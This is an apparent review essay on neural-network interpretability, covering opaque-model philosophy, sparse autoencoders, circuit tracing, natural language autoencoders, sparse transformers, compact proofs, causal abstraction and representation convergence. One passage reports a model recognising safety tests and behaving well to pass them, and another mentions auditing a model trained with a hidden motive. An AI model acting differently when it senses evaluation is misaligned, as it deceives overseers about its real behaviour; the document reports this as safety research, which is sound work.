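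Fleisher agrees that a person refused a loan is owed the true reason. He or she also admits that LIME and SHAP, another popular method, can pick out different features as the most important in the same decision. Fleisher is therefore defending what such methods could achieve in principle, and each explanation still needs its own evidence.

### Learning about the world from an opaque model

Scientists often use a network to learn about something else, such as a disease, and may not care about the network itself. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that the main obstacle in these cases is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

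She starts with a model that is easy to understand. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a board, to represent people of two races, and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. A coin with eight neighbours stays if at least three of them match it. Even with this mild preference, the board ends up segregated. But the model alone shows only how segregation *could* happen. To learn why a real city is segregated, researchers need evidence about what makes people there move, and they began to collect it only many years later.

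Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can help them understand which moles need a biopsy.
- Deep Patient predicts 78 medical conditions from health records. It had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, perhaps because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that Deep Patient partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests, so it is a weaker guide to what causes disease.
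- The third network guesses sexual orientation from faces. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man from dating websites, it could tell which was which 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and styles of photography, which have nothing to do with that theory.

Since all three networks are equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that something else explains why people can learn more from some than from others. This shows that outside evidence matters, but not that opacity is harmless, because she doesn't compare them with a less opaque network. Understanding more of a network can also reduce link uncertainty. Sullivan herself recommends saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected the output, to detect when a classifier identifies wolves by the snow behind them.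 Such a map provides some of the partial transparency that Creel defends.

A later paper, *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* (Sullivan, 2022), argues that the need for transparency depends on inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a conclusion that turns out to be false. As this risk rises, scientists need stronger outside evidence for a model and more transparency about the inferences it makes. A network that suggests which molecules to test next could therefore stay more opaque than one that helps decide who has surgery.

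### Using a model that people can read

Rudin draws a different conclusion about decisions that could seriously harm someone. She argues that people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones. Like Rao, she points out that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. She adds that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who can't identify the other 10% has no reason to trust the explanation in any particular case.

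Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict reoffending. It is opaque because its owner keeps it secret, and it uses more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff make an error in 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one. Rudin reports that a list of three if-then rules, which uses only age and the number of past crimes, is just as accurate. Similarly, when she predicted failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the models helped her team find mistakes in the data, and fixing these improved the predictions much more than switching methods did.

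Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had never seen a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts such as age or income. For images, she argues more cautiously that designers can build in some kinds of interpretability without losing accuracy. Fleisher notes that many developers still think deep networks are much better at recognising images, translating and playing games.

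When a three-rule list is as accurate as a complicated model, we learn that a short rule can do the task that well, but not that the complicated model uses that rule. Two yes-or-no models that are each right 65% of the time could disagree about as many as 70% of people if they never make the same mistake. A court that switches to the short list knows how its new tool works but understands the old one no better than before. So Rudin's examples count against the claim that useful rules must be long, but they don't show that people can understand the rules that networks learn.

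In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues say the field is divided between people who think only models designed to be explained can be explained and people who think opaque models can be too. They call for new approaches that avoid this choice, and warn that false but convincing explanations create unsupported confidence.

### Useful results or full understanding?

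Researchers disagree about how fully they should try to understand networks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had stopped pursuing complete explanations of networks. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had also led the study of modular addition. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and measures its progress on "proxy tasks", which are tests on today's models that give a clear result. In one such task, one group of researchers trains a model to have a hidden goal, and another group tries to discover it.

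The team's main example comes from Anthropic. In the company's standard safety tests, the rate of bad behaviour by its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had fallen to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood only a small part of what was happening inside the model, but that was enough to show that the original result was misleading.

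The team also has reasons to doubt that a full account is achievable. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which still fail to reproduce part of a network's activity, and it sees no sign of this error going away. It expected classifiers built from a few of the autoencoders' features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly didn't. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate, an effect called "self-repair" that makes it hard to tell what the disabled part did. The team still considers full explanation a reasonable bet for some researchers.

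Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends that bet in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao compares partial methods to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works. The fix may hold, but nobody knows when it will fail. People who know why a safety method works can better predict whether it will work on the next model. This is a good argument for more understanding, and the Anthropic example illustrates it. Subtracting the direction only partly suppressed the model's awareness of tests, so the true rate of bad behaviour could be higher than 8%, and a partial account isn't enough to tell how much higher.

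Gao points to quick progress. In 2022, researchers needed over 1,500 channels (more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each) to explain one simple behaviour of a language model. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and units. But the team does this in new models that it trains to be easy to interpret, so the comparison isn't exact, and Gao only guesses that the method will extend to existing models. Every current method scores zero on the strictest existing measures of understanding, and Gao accepts that full understanding might be impossible.

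In the discussion below Gao's essay, one critic argues that it is, because networks absorb more detail than a person can hold, which is much the same reason that Lillicrap and Kording gave. The critic adds that letting people look up one question at a time doesn't solve the problem, because to be certain of any answer they would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. The pragmatic programme has critics too. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one doubts that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another researcher replies that the great majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

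In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues treat both programmes as active and suggest that networks designed to be interpretable, like those Gao's team trains, could combine the two. Their suggestion is close to Rudin's advice, except that the readable model is still a neural network. They leave open whether such networks can ever be completely understood, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that the designs will become efficient enough for the most advanced models.

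A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay raised a possibility between the two programmes. Researchers might be able to divide all the relevant inputs into small regions and explain the network's behaviour in each, but find no single explanation that covers them all. They could then answer almost any particular question about the network, as LIME does for the loan applicant, but they would need to know where each explanation stops being true.

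## How much of a large network's behaviour do short explanations capture?

People disagree about whether learned rules have short explanations. Part of the disagreement is about how much of a network's behaviour an explanation of readable length accounts for, which researchers can measure. A score has to include how much accuracy the explanation gives up. It also has to include the explanation's length, because a printout of the weights is perfectly accurate but nobody can use it. Researchers also need to test whether the network works as the explanation describes, since two different methods can give the same answers. They usually do this by altering part of the network's activity and checking whether the output changes as the explanation predicts.

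A common measure of an explanation's accuracy is the share of variance it explains. Suppose a unit's activity on four inputs is 1, 3, 5 and 7, and an explanation predicts 2, 3, 5 and 6. Its squared errors add up to 2. Always guessing the average, 4, would give squared errors that add up to 20, so the explanation accounts for 1 − 2/20, or 90%, of the variance.

An explanation can account for most of the variance in a network's activity and still explain none of its behaviour. For example, if one unit's activity varies a lot but doesn't affect the output, and another's varies slightly but determines it, explaining only the first unit could account for 99% of the variance.

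### Dictionaries of features

Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few dictionary items, reached a commercial language model when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied them to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Let x be the activity of one layer, dᵢ the direction in the dictionary for item i, and fᵢ the strength of that item, which can't be negative. Training adjusts the dictionary to reduce the average of

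‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, where x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The first term measures what the reconstruction x̂ misses. The second charges for every item in use, and λ sets the price.

Suppose the activity is (3, 4), b is zero, and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. The first two directions reproduce the activity at strengths 3 and 4, with a penalty of 7λ. The third reproduces it alone at strength 5, with a penalty of 5λ, so the method selects the third. However, a strength slightly below 5 gives a lower total. If λ is 1, a strength of 5 gives a total of 5, while a strength of 4.5 gives a squared error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5, for a total of 4.75. This objective therefore leaves some activity unexplained even when the dictionary contains the right item.

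The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on each token (a word or piece of a word), and they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. About 65% of the features were inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million in use. The description of any one token is therefore fairly short, but it draws on an enormous dictionary. Studying each feature in use for one minute, without breaks, would take more than 22 years.

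Templeton and colleagues tested some features by asking another model to judge whether the text that activated a feature matched its proposed meaning, and by changing the feature's strength to see whether the original model's behaviour changed accordingly. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other text, including mentions of other bridges and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that names like "Golden Gate Bridge" give a false sense of security, because most of the time that feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is a serious objection to using the name as an explanation, because a person who relied on the name would predict the feature's strongest responses correctly but most of the others wrongly.

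These dictionaries also described only one layer, halfway through the model. They could help people work out what the model represented there, but not how it calculated or used that representation.

### Tracing one answer at a time

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the method from describing a network's activity to describing its computation. They trained features that read the activity at one layer and reproduce what the hidden units contribute at that layer and later ones. Substituting these features for the hidden units gives a "replacement model" whose parts are easier to interpret.

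For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement used 10 million features, with 88 active per token, and had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, it used 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and the error was 21.7%. Small errors add up from layer to layer. The replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only about 50% of test prompts. (The researchers had excluded the easiest prompts, on which the original was more than 80% confident, and those it got wrong.)

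To study a single prompt, the researchers add "error nodes" that restore everything the features missed, and they keep the attention step as it was in the original run. The output then matches the original perfectly, but only because they have put in the missing activity by hand. From this corrected version they draw an attribution graph, in which arrows show how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so the share of influence that comes from them measures how much the graph fails to explain.

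Suppose 80% of the input to every feature comes from other features or the prompt, and the rest comes from error nodes. After two steps, 64% of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt, and after three steps, 51% does. Ameisen and colleagues therefore report two scores. The completeness score gives partial credit for each step that features explain, while the replacement score counts only influence that traces all the way back to the prompt. A representative graph from the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61.

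A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so the researchers delete the least influential parts. This gives a direct measure of how accuracy falls as an explanation gets shorter. For one prompt, in which the model had to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
| --- | --- |
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowers the score by only about a fifth, but a person would still have to interpret those 55 nodes to partly explain one output token.

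In the best cases, experiments on the original model confirm predictions made from the graphs. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained one path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain.

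Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say that even these successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is a rough, subjective judgment by the people who built the method, but it is useful because most papers of this kind report only the successes.

Some of the failures happen because the method copies the attention step from the original run, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a question that asks when World War II ended and offers three years labelled A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the correct option, but it leaves out the more important step of how the model identified 1945 as correct.

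In another case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with misspellings and odd capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, which represent activity the explanation doesn't account for, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal. This unexplained activity can therefore affect what a network does.

The features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger dictionaries divided the contexts even more finely. The researchers often group such features by hand, which makes the graph smaller but loses information.

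Even the names researchers give to features can be wrong. In a study of how the same model adds two-digit numbers, researchers took one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They found the mistake because they could test every possible sum. Nobody can test every possible input for a feature that seems to represent a kind of refusal.

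Finally, the replacement may work differently from the original. When the researchers disturbed both in the same way, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew substantially over later layers. So a graph is better evidence about neighbouring steps than about a long chain of them.

### Squeezing activity through English

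Natural language autoencoders use English instead of a fixed dictionary. One network describes a model's activity in English, and a second rebuilds the activity from that description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both networks as copies of the model and first train them on summaries that Claude wrote. At this stage, the pair typically recovers 30% to 40% of the variance in the activity. The researchers then reward the first network for descriptions that let the second rebuild the activity accurately, which raises the figure to between 60% and 80%. Each description is less than 500 tokens long.

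This is a lot to recover from a few paragraphs, but the reward doesn't require the paragraphs to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text became gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. The two networks could in principle develop a private code that looks like English but means something else.

To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The second network still rebuilt the activity almost as well, so it wasn't relying on a code in the exact wording. They also tested whether the content of a description affects behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot, and the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and made matching changes elsewhere in the description. They then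 calculated how this altered the rebuilt activity and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, but only about half the time.

Descriptions can also lead to discoveries that people can check in other ways. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The other language appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They later found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

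Yet many statements in the descriptions are false. According to *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, a later study of the method, the statements for Claude Opus 4.6 were accurate 64% of the time when they were about the theme of the text, 28% when about a person or other entity, and 24% when about a detail. These figures measure whether a statement fits the text the model was reading. There is no known ground truth for checking statements about the model's internal reasoning.

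The same study trained two autoencoders on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. One began with ordinary descriptions from Claude. For the other, the researchers told Claude to write descriptions in which every statement was false. The table shows the results before and after the training that rewards good reconstruction:

| Initial descriptions | Variance recovered, before and after | Accurate statements, before and after |
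| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 61%, then 70% | 21%, then 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 33%, then 68% | 0.08%, then 0.7% |

The autoencoder that began with false descriptions eventually reconstructed the activity almost as well as the other, even though over 99% of its statements were still wrong. Training also made the ordinary descriptions less accurate while improving the reconstruction. The share of variance recovered therefore does not measure how much a reader learns.

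One likely reason is that even the false descriptions quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the paragraph about that word provides most of the information needed for the reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on these final paragraphs recovered 67% of the variance. The false statements might also carry information indirectly. If the second network learns that claims about Portuguese fishing villages tend to accompany texts about crafts, it can use them to rebuild the right activity. Such a claim would keep its meaning when translated into French, so the paraphrasing test can't detect this problem. The test shows that the second network uses the meaning of the words, but a reader who believed the false claims would still be misled.

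The Qwen model and its training set were small, and its descriptions were much less accurate than those for Claude Opus 4.6, so the problem may be milder in larger models. *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that a different reward reduces confabulation.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (Fraser-Taliente et al., Anthropic, 2026) recommends reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method. The descriptions are therefore useful for finding hypotheses. In one test, an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model, without seeing the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% of the time with other tools. But a description of what a model represents at one moment doesn't explain its decision rule, and according to the paper, the method doesn't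 yet reveal the algorithms a model uses.

### Networks with few connections

The methods described so far try to simplify a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead trained language models at OpenAI to have few connections from the start. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained, so each unit could interact with few others.

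The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could do the task well when every other part was fixed at its average activity. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits that performed equally well in ordinary models of similar ability. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, which rules out the possibility that the network normally did the task some other way.

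One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, determines whether quoted text ends with a single or a double quotation mark. One unit detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention step uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the circuit can tell them apart. But after 20 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.1, and the circuit should misclassify it as a simple list.

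The real network makes this mistake on long lists. It also closes a simple list with two brackets if an earlier comment contains an unmatched bracket. The researchers worked out both weaknesses from the circuit, and the problem with long lists also appeared in ordinary networks of similar ability. Predicting errors that nobody would expect from a description of the task is much better evidence of understanding than a high reconstruction score.

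These successes are narrow. Gao and colleagues chose three tasks for close study because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The bracket circuit is also heavily connected to the rest of the network. Its six main channels have 283 connections to other parts, and components that the researchers left out of their explanation have another 1,217.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed makes it easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers have had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

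They have also tried to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones, by training a sparse model alongside an existing one with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one and carried the change across a bridge, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Since then, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) has reported that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of a sparse model's non-zero weights, far more than in ordinary models.

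All of this is consistent with a pessimistic view. If people can get small circuits only by training a much less efficient network, efficient networks may work well because they don't have small circuits. Gao and colleagues themselves consider it possible that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

### Proofs that get shorter with understanding

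Each of these evaluations uses a sample of inputs, so an explanation could fail badly on inputs that nobody tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter measure, the length of a mathematical proof that the network reaches a certain accuracy over all possible inputs. It is possible to prove a network's accuracy without understanding it by running every input, but someone who understands the network can skip most of that work and write a shorter proof.

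Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks give larger numbers more attention and copy whatever they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. At that ratio, if the numbers are 5, 9, 20 and 21, about 77% of the attention goes to 21 and almost all the rest to 20, so the network outputs 21.

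A proof can use parts of this account to reduce the number of cases. For example, the order of the four numbers hardly matters, and the calculation separates into paths that a proof can check independently. The researchers then need to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers and can draw conclusions about the others. Wherever a proof relies on an explanation that leaves something out, it has to assume that the missing part does as much harm as possible. A wrong or incomplete explanation therefore gives a weaker guarantee. Here are averages for three of their 102 kinds of proof:

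| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Separates the network's paths | about 34 million | 95.31% | about 16,000 |
| Uses more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% | about 8,000 |

The last column counts the separate numbers that the proof takes as given, without explaining them. Running every input means recording 64 scores for each of 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy, so the explanation it relies on captures much of the network's behaviour. The third is about 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much weaker.

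Gross and colleagues trace much of this loss to small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose an explanation gives the right answer a 3-point lead, and each of three unexplained parts could change that lead by up to 1.5 points. In practice their effects might nearly cancel, but a proof has to allow for a drop of 4.5 points, which would put a wrong answer ahead. In a network with many layers, such allowances can quickly make a guarantee useless.

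This measure is therefore demanding, and people may not always need one so strict. An engineer can predict that a bridge will stand without assuming that every gust of wind pushes in the worst possible direction at once. But unlike with the other measures, vague names and well-chosen examples can't improve the result. The task is tiny, though, and nobody has a comparable proof for a commercial language model.

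### When any network fits any algorithm

Many researchers use causal abstraction to test an explanation of a network. They write the explanation as an algorithm with intermediate steps and look for parts of the network that correspond to those steps. They then swap the activity of those parts between runs on different inputs and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

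*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of a network with four inputs, each 0 or 1, and an algorithm that might describe how it works. The algorithm checks whether the first two inputs match, checks whether the last two match, and answers yes if the two checks agree. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is no. To test the network, a researcher can replace the activity that represents the first pair with the corresponding activity from a run on 1, 0, 0, 0, where that pair doesn't match. Neither pair now matches, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes. If the network's output matches the algorithm's answer after every such swap, the algorithm corresponds exactly to the network.

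In a large network, a step of the algorithm may correspond to a pattern across many units rather than to particular ones. Researchers therefore translate the units' activity into another set of numbers, make the swap there, and translate the result back. They usually allow only linear translations, which form weighted sums of that activity. However, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity, and there is evidence that networks represent some things in more complicated ways.

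Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's values can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activity. The activity then identifies the input, so a complicated enough translation can compute the algorithm's intermediate value from it. After a swap, the translation can convert the result into activity that makes the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The translation is then computing the algorithm's steps, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

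This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues had language models complete sentences such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Ana". With flexible translations, models with random weights, which had learned nothing, matched an algorithm for this task on 100% of the swaps. So did small trained models that can't do the task. The usual test would have implied that all of these models used the algorithm.

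The researchers call the result a dilemma. Allowing only linear translations may miss information that a network uses, but allowing any translation makes the test meaningless, and there is no principled point at which to stop in between. Philosophers met a similar problem when they tried to say what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation, because with a loose enough mapping between states, almost anything seems to carry out every computation.

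A natural response is to count the translation as part of the explanation. An explanation that pairs a ten-line algorithm with a translation as complicated as the network would then not be short. Sutter and colleagues found that as training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so the translation's complexity is informative about the network. But people would still have to decide how much extra complexity to accept for a gain in accuracy.

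Geiger and colleagues suggest approaching the problem through generalisation and prediction. A translation that only stores the right answer for each familiar input can't be expected to work on new ones. The account of the bracket circuit does well by this standard, because it led researchers to find mistakes the network makes on inputs outside the original task. It also doesn't need a flexible translation, because its parts are the network's own units.

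This objection applies to the other methods to different degrees. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs rebuild activity from weighted sums of features, which limits what the translation can do. Natural language autoencoders are much more exposed, because each of their two translators is a language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the network that writes the descriptions could make its own inferences and describe things the activity doesn't contain. The autoencoder that learned from false descriptions is a clear example of a powerful translator making up for a bad explanation.

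### What the unexplained part contains

In their survey, Barez and colleagues list evaluation, incompleteness and scaling among the field's open problems. Researchers currently use different tests to judge explanations, so the percentages for different methods aren't comparable. For example, an autoencoder that recovers 70% of a layer's variance hasn't explained more than an attribution graph with a replacement score of 0.61, because the autoencoder covers only one point in the chain of calculations that the graph covers. Barez and colleagues propose a common protocol for judging explanations along five dimensions. They also warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

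It is reasonable to conclude that some behaviours of large commercial models have explanations that are short enough to read and correctly predict what happens when researchers intervene. The Dallas example is hard to explain otherwise. But these examples don't show that most behaviours have such explanations, because the researchers chose them from the successes, and a method that finds only simple mechanisms would make even a complex network look simple.

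Nobody has a short account of most of what any large language model does. Where researchers have compared explanations of different lengths, the shorter ones were less accurate, and some of what they missed was important. These findings don't show that no short account exists. Some of the unexplained activity comes from known faults in the tools, such as the penalty that makes sparse autoencoders understate the strength of their features and the omission of attention from attribution graphs. Larger dictionaries of features have also reduced the error, but with diminishing returns, and Google DeepMind's researchers saw no sign that the error would disappear.

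If networks have short rules, most of the unexplained remainder should be noise or a fault of the tools. That was so for the network that learned modular addition, which became more accurate when researchers replaced its scores with those from their formula. If the rules are long and can't be shortened, the remainder should contain many small effects that each matter in some case, and removing it should make the network worse in many unrelated ways. The refusal that the researchers couldn't trace shows that the remainder in a large model includes at least some effects that matter. It doesn't show whether those effects lack a short description or whether the dictionary had no features for such an unusual prompt.

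## Do networks and people come to use the same features?

People can explain a network much more easily if it relies on features that they already use. Some researchers expect networks to learn such features without anyone planning it, because people and networks have to make sense of the same world. If a few features are far better for that than the rest, every good learner should end up with them, and networks would rarely use features that are alien to people.

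### Concepts that the world supplies

John Wentworth, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, set out one form of this argument in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). A gear contains a vast number of atoms, but to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do, you need only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. A few numbers can likewise summarise a gas or a liquid, because the chaotic motion of the molecules soon erases information about where each one started. Wentworth calls such summaries natural because he expects very different kinds of mind to settle on them.

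His hypothesis has three parts:

- For most physical systems, a short summary contains everything that matters far away.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many kinds of learning system come to use roughly the same summaries.

The argument against alien concepts depends on all three claims. If only the second were false, networks would share concepts that no person has.

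Readers who commented on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* objected that even people don't all share the same concepts. Traditional Polynesian sailors, for example, navigate by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand the island's purpose, and the sailors had just as much trouble with maps drawn from above. One reader suggested separating the claim that useful short summaries exist from the claim that only one set of them is right. The success of science supports the first claim, but only the second would guarantee that people and machines think in the same terms.

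Wentworth replied that people's needs do affect which abstractions they use, so a tribe on an equatorial island may have no concept of snow. But he thinks natural abstractions are discrete, meaning that two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow can't have very slightly different ones. Otherwise, nobody could learn a word from a handful of examples. This is a reasonable account of how people learn "snow", but machines could still have natural concepts that people lack. One reader pointed out that some ancient cultures had no number zero. People today may lack a concept just as basic, which could be merely unfamiliar, as zero once was. A natural abstraction can also be too long to hold in mind. Wentworth's example is the genetic sequence that trees have in common, which people can name and study without being able to recite it.

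### Counting shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) similarly proposes that neural networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so a network that learns from either should come to represent that world.

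"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that networks come to represent data in more similar ways as they become more capable. Its main reason is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so networks that can do more have fewer ways to differ. It adds that larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and that training favours simple solutions.

They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world made of separate events. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together. If such a network learns perfectly, the similarity it assigns to events a and b is, apart from a constant,

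log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur together. Suppose red and orange each make up 10% of the colours in a set of pictures. If they were unrelated, 1% of neighbouring pairs would be red with orange. If the real figure is 4%, their similarity is the natural logarithm of 4, or 1.39. Anything that records every event without loss, whether a camera or a writer, will produce the same probabilities and therefore the same similarities. Real observations do lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. No caption fully conveys a total eclipse, and it is hard to photograph a belief in freedom of speech.

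To test the hypothesis on real networks, the researchers took 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, they found the 10 others that a vision network represented most similarly. They then found the 10 captions that a language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same 10 pictures. Three matches gave a score of 0.3, and the final score was the average over all the pictures. Unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

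Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher on similarity to vision networks, but the highest score was only 0.16. This is 16 times the level expected by chance, though more than eight in ten neighbours were still different. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference between the networks.

### Three re-tests that disagree

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons large networks can seem more alike than they are. Some similarity measures give a positive score even to unrelated sets of numbers, and this false similarity grows with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so their best match is more likely to be high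 by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so they no longer belonged to the right pictures. They repeated this many times, recorded the best match each time, and set the new zero at a score that few shuffles exceeded. If s is the original score and t is this threshold, the corrected score is (s − t)/(1 − t), or 0 if s is below t. Suppose a small network scores 0.20 with a threshold of 0.13, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35. The large network's original score is twice as high, but both corrected scores are about 0.08.

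After this correction, measures that compare the similarities between all pairs of items mostly lost their upward trend. For one of them, the correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the shared-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about how far apart items are.

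Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even the neighbours agree in any detail. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is the nearest 1%, and in a collection that small the closest match to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle. With millions of items, a vision network can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the agreement score for one pair of a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so size alone doesn't explain the fall. But counting the nearest 1% of the larger collection, instead of the nearest ten, brought agreement between vision and language networks back to about its earlier level.

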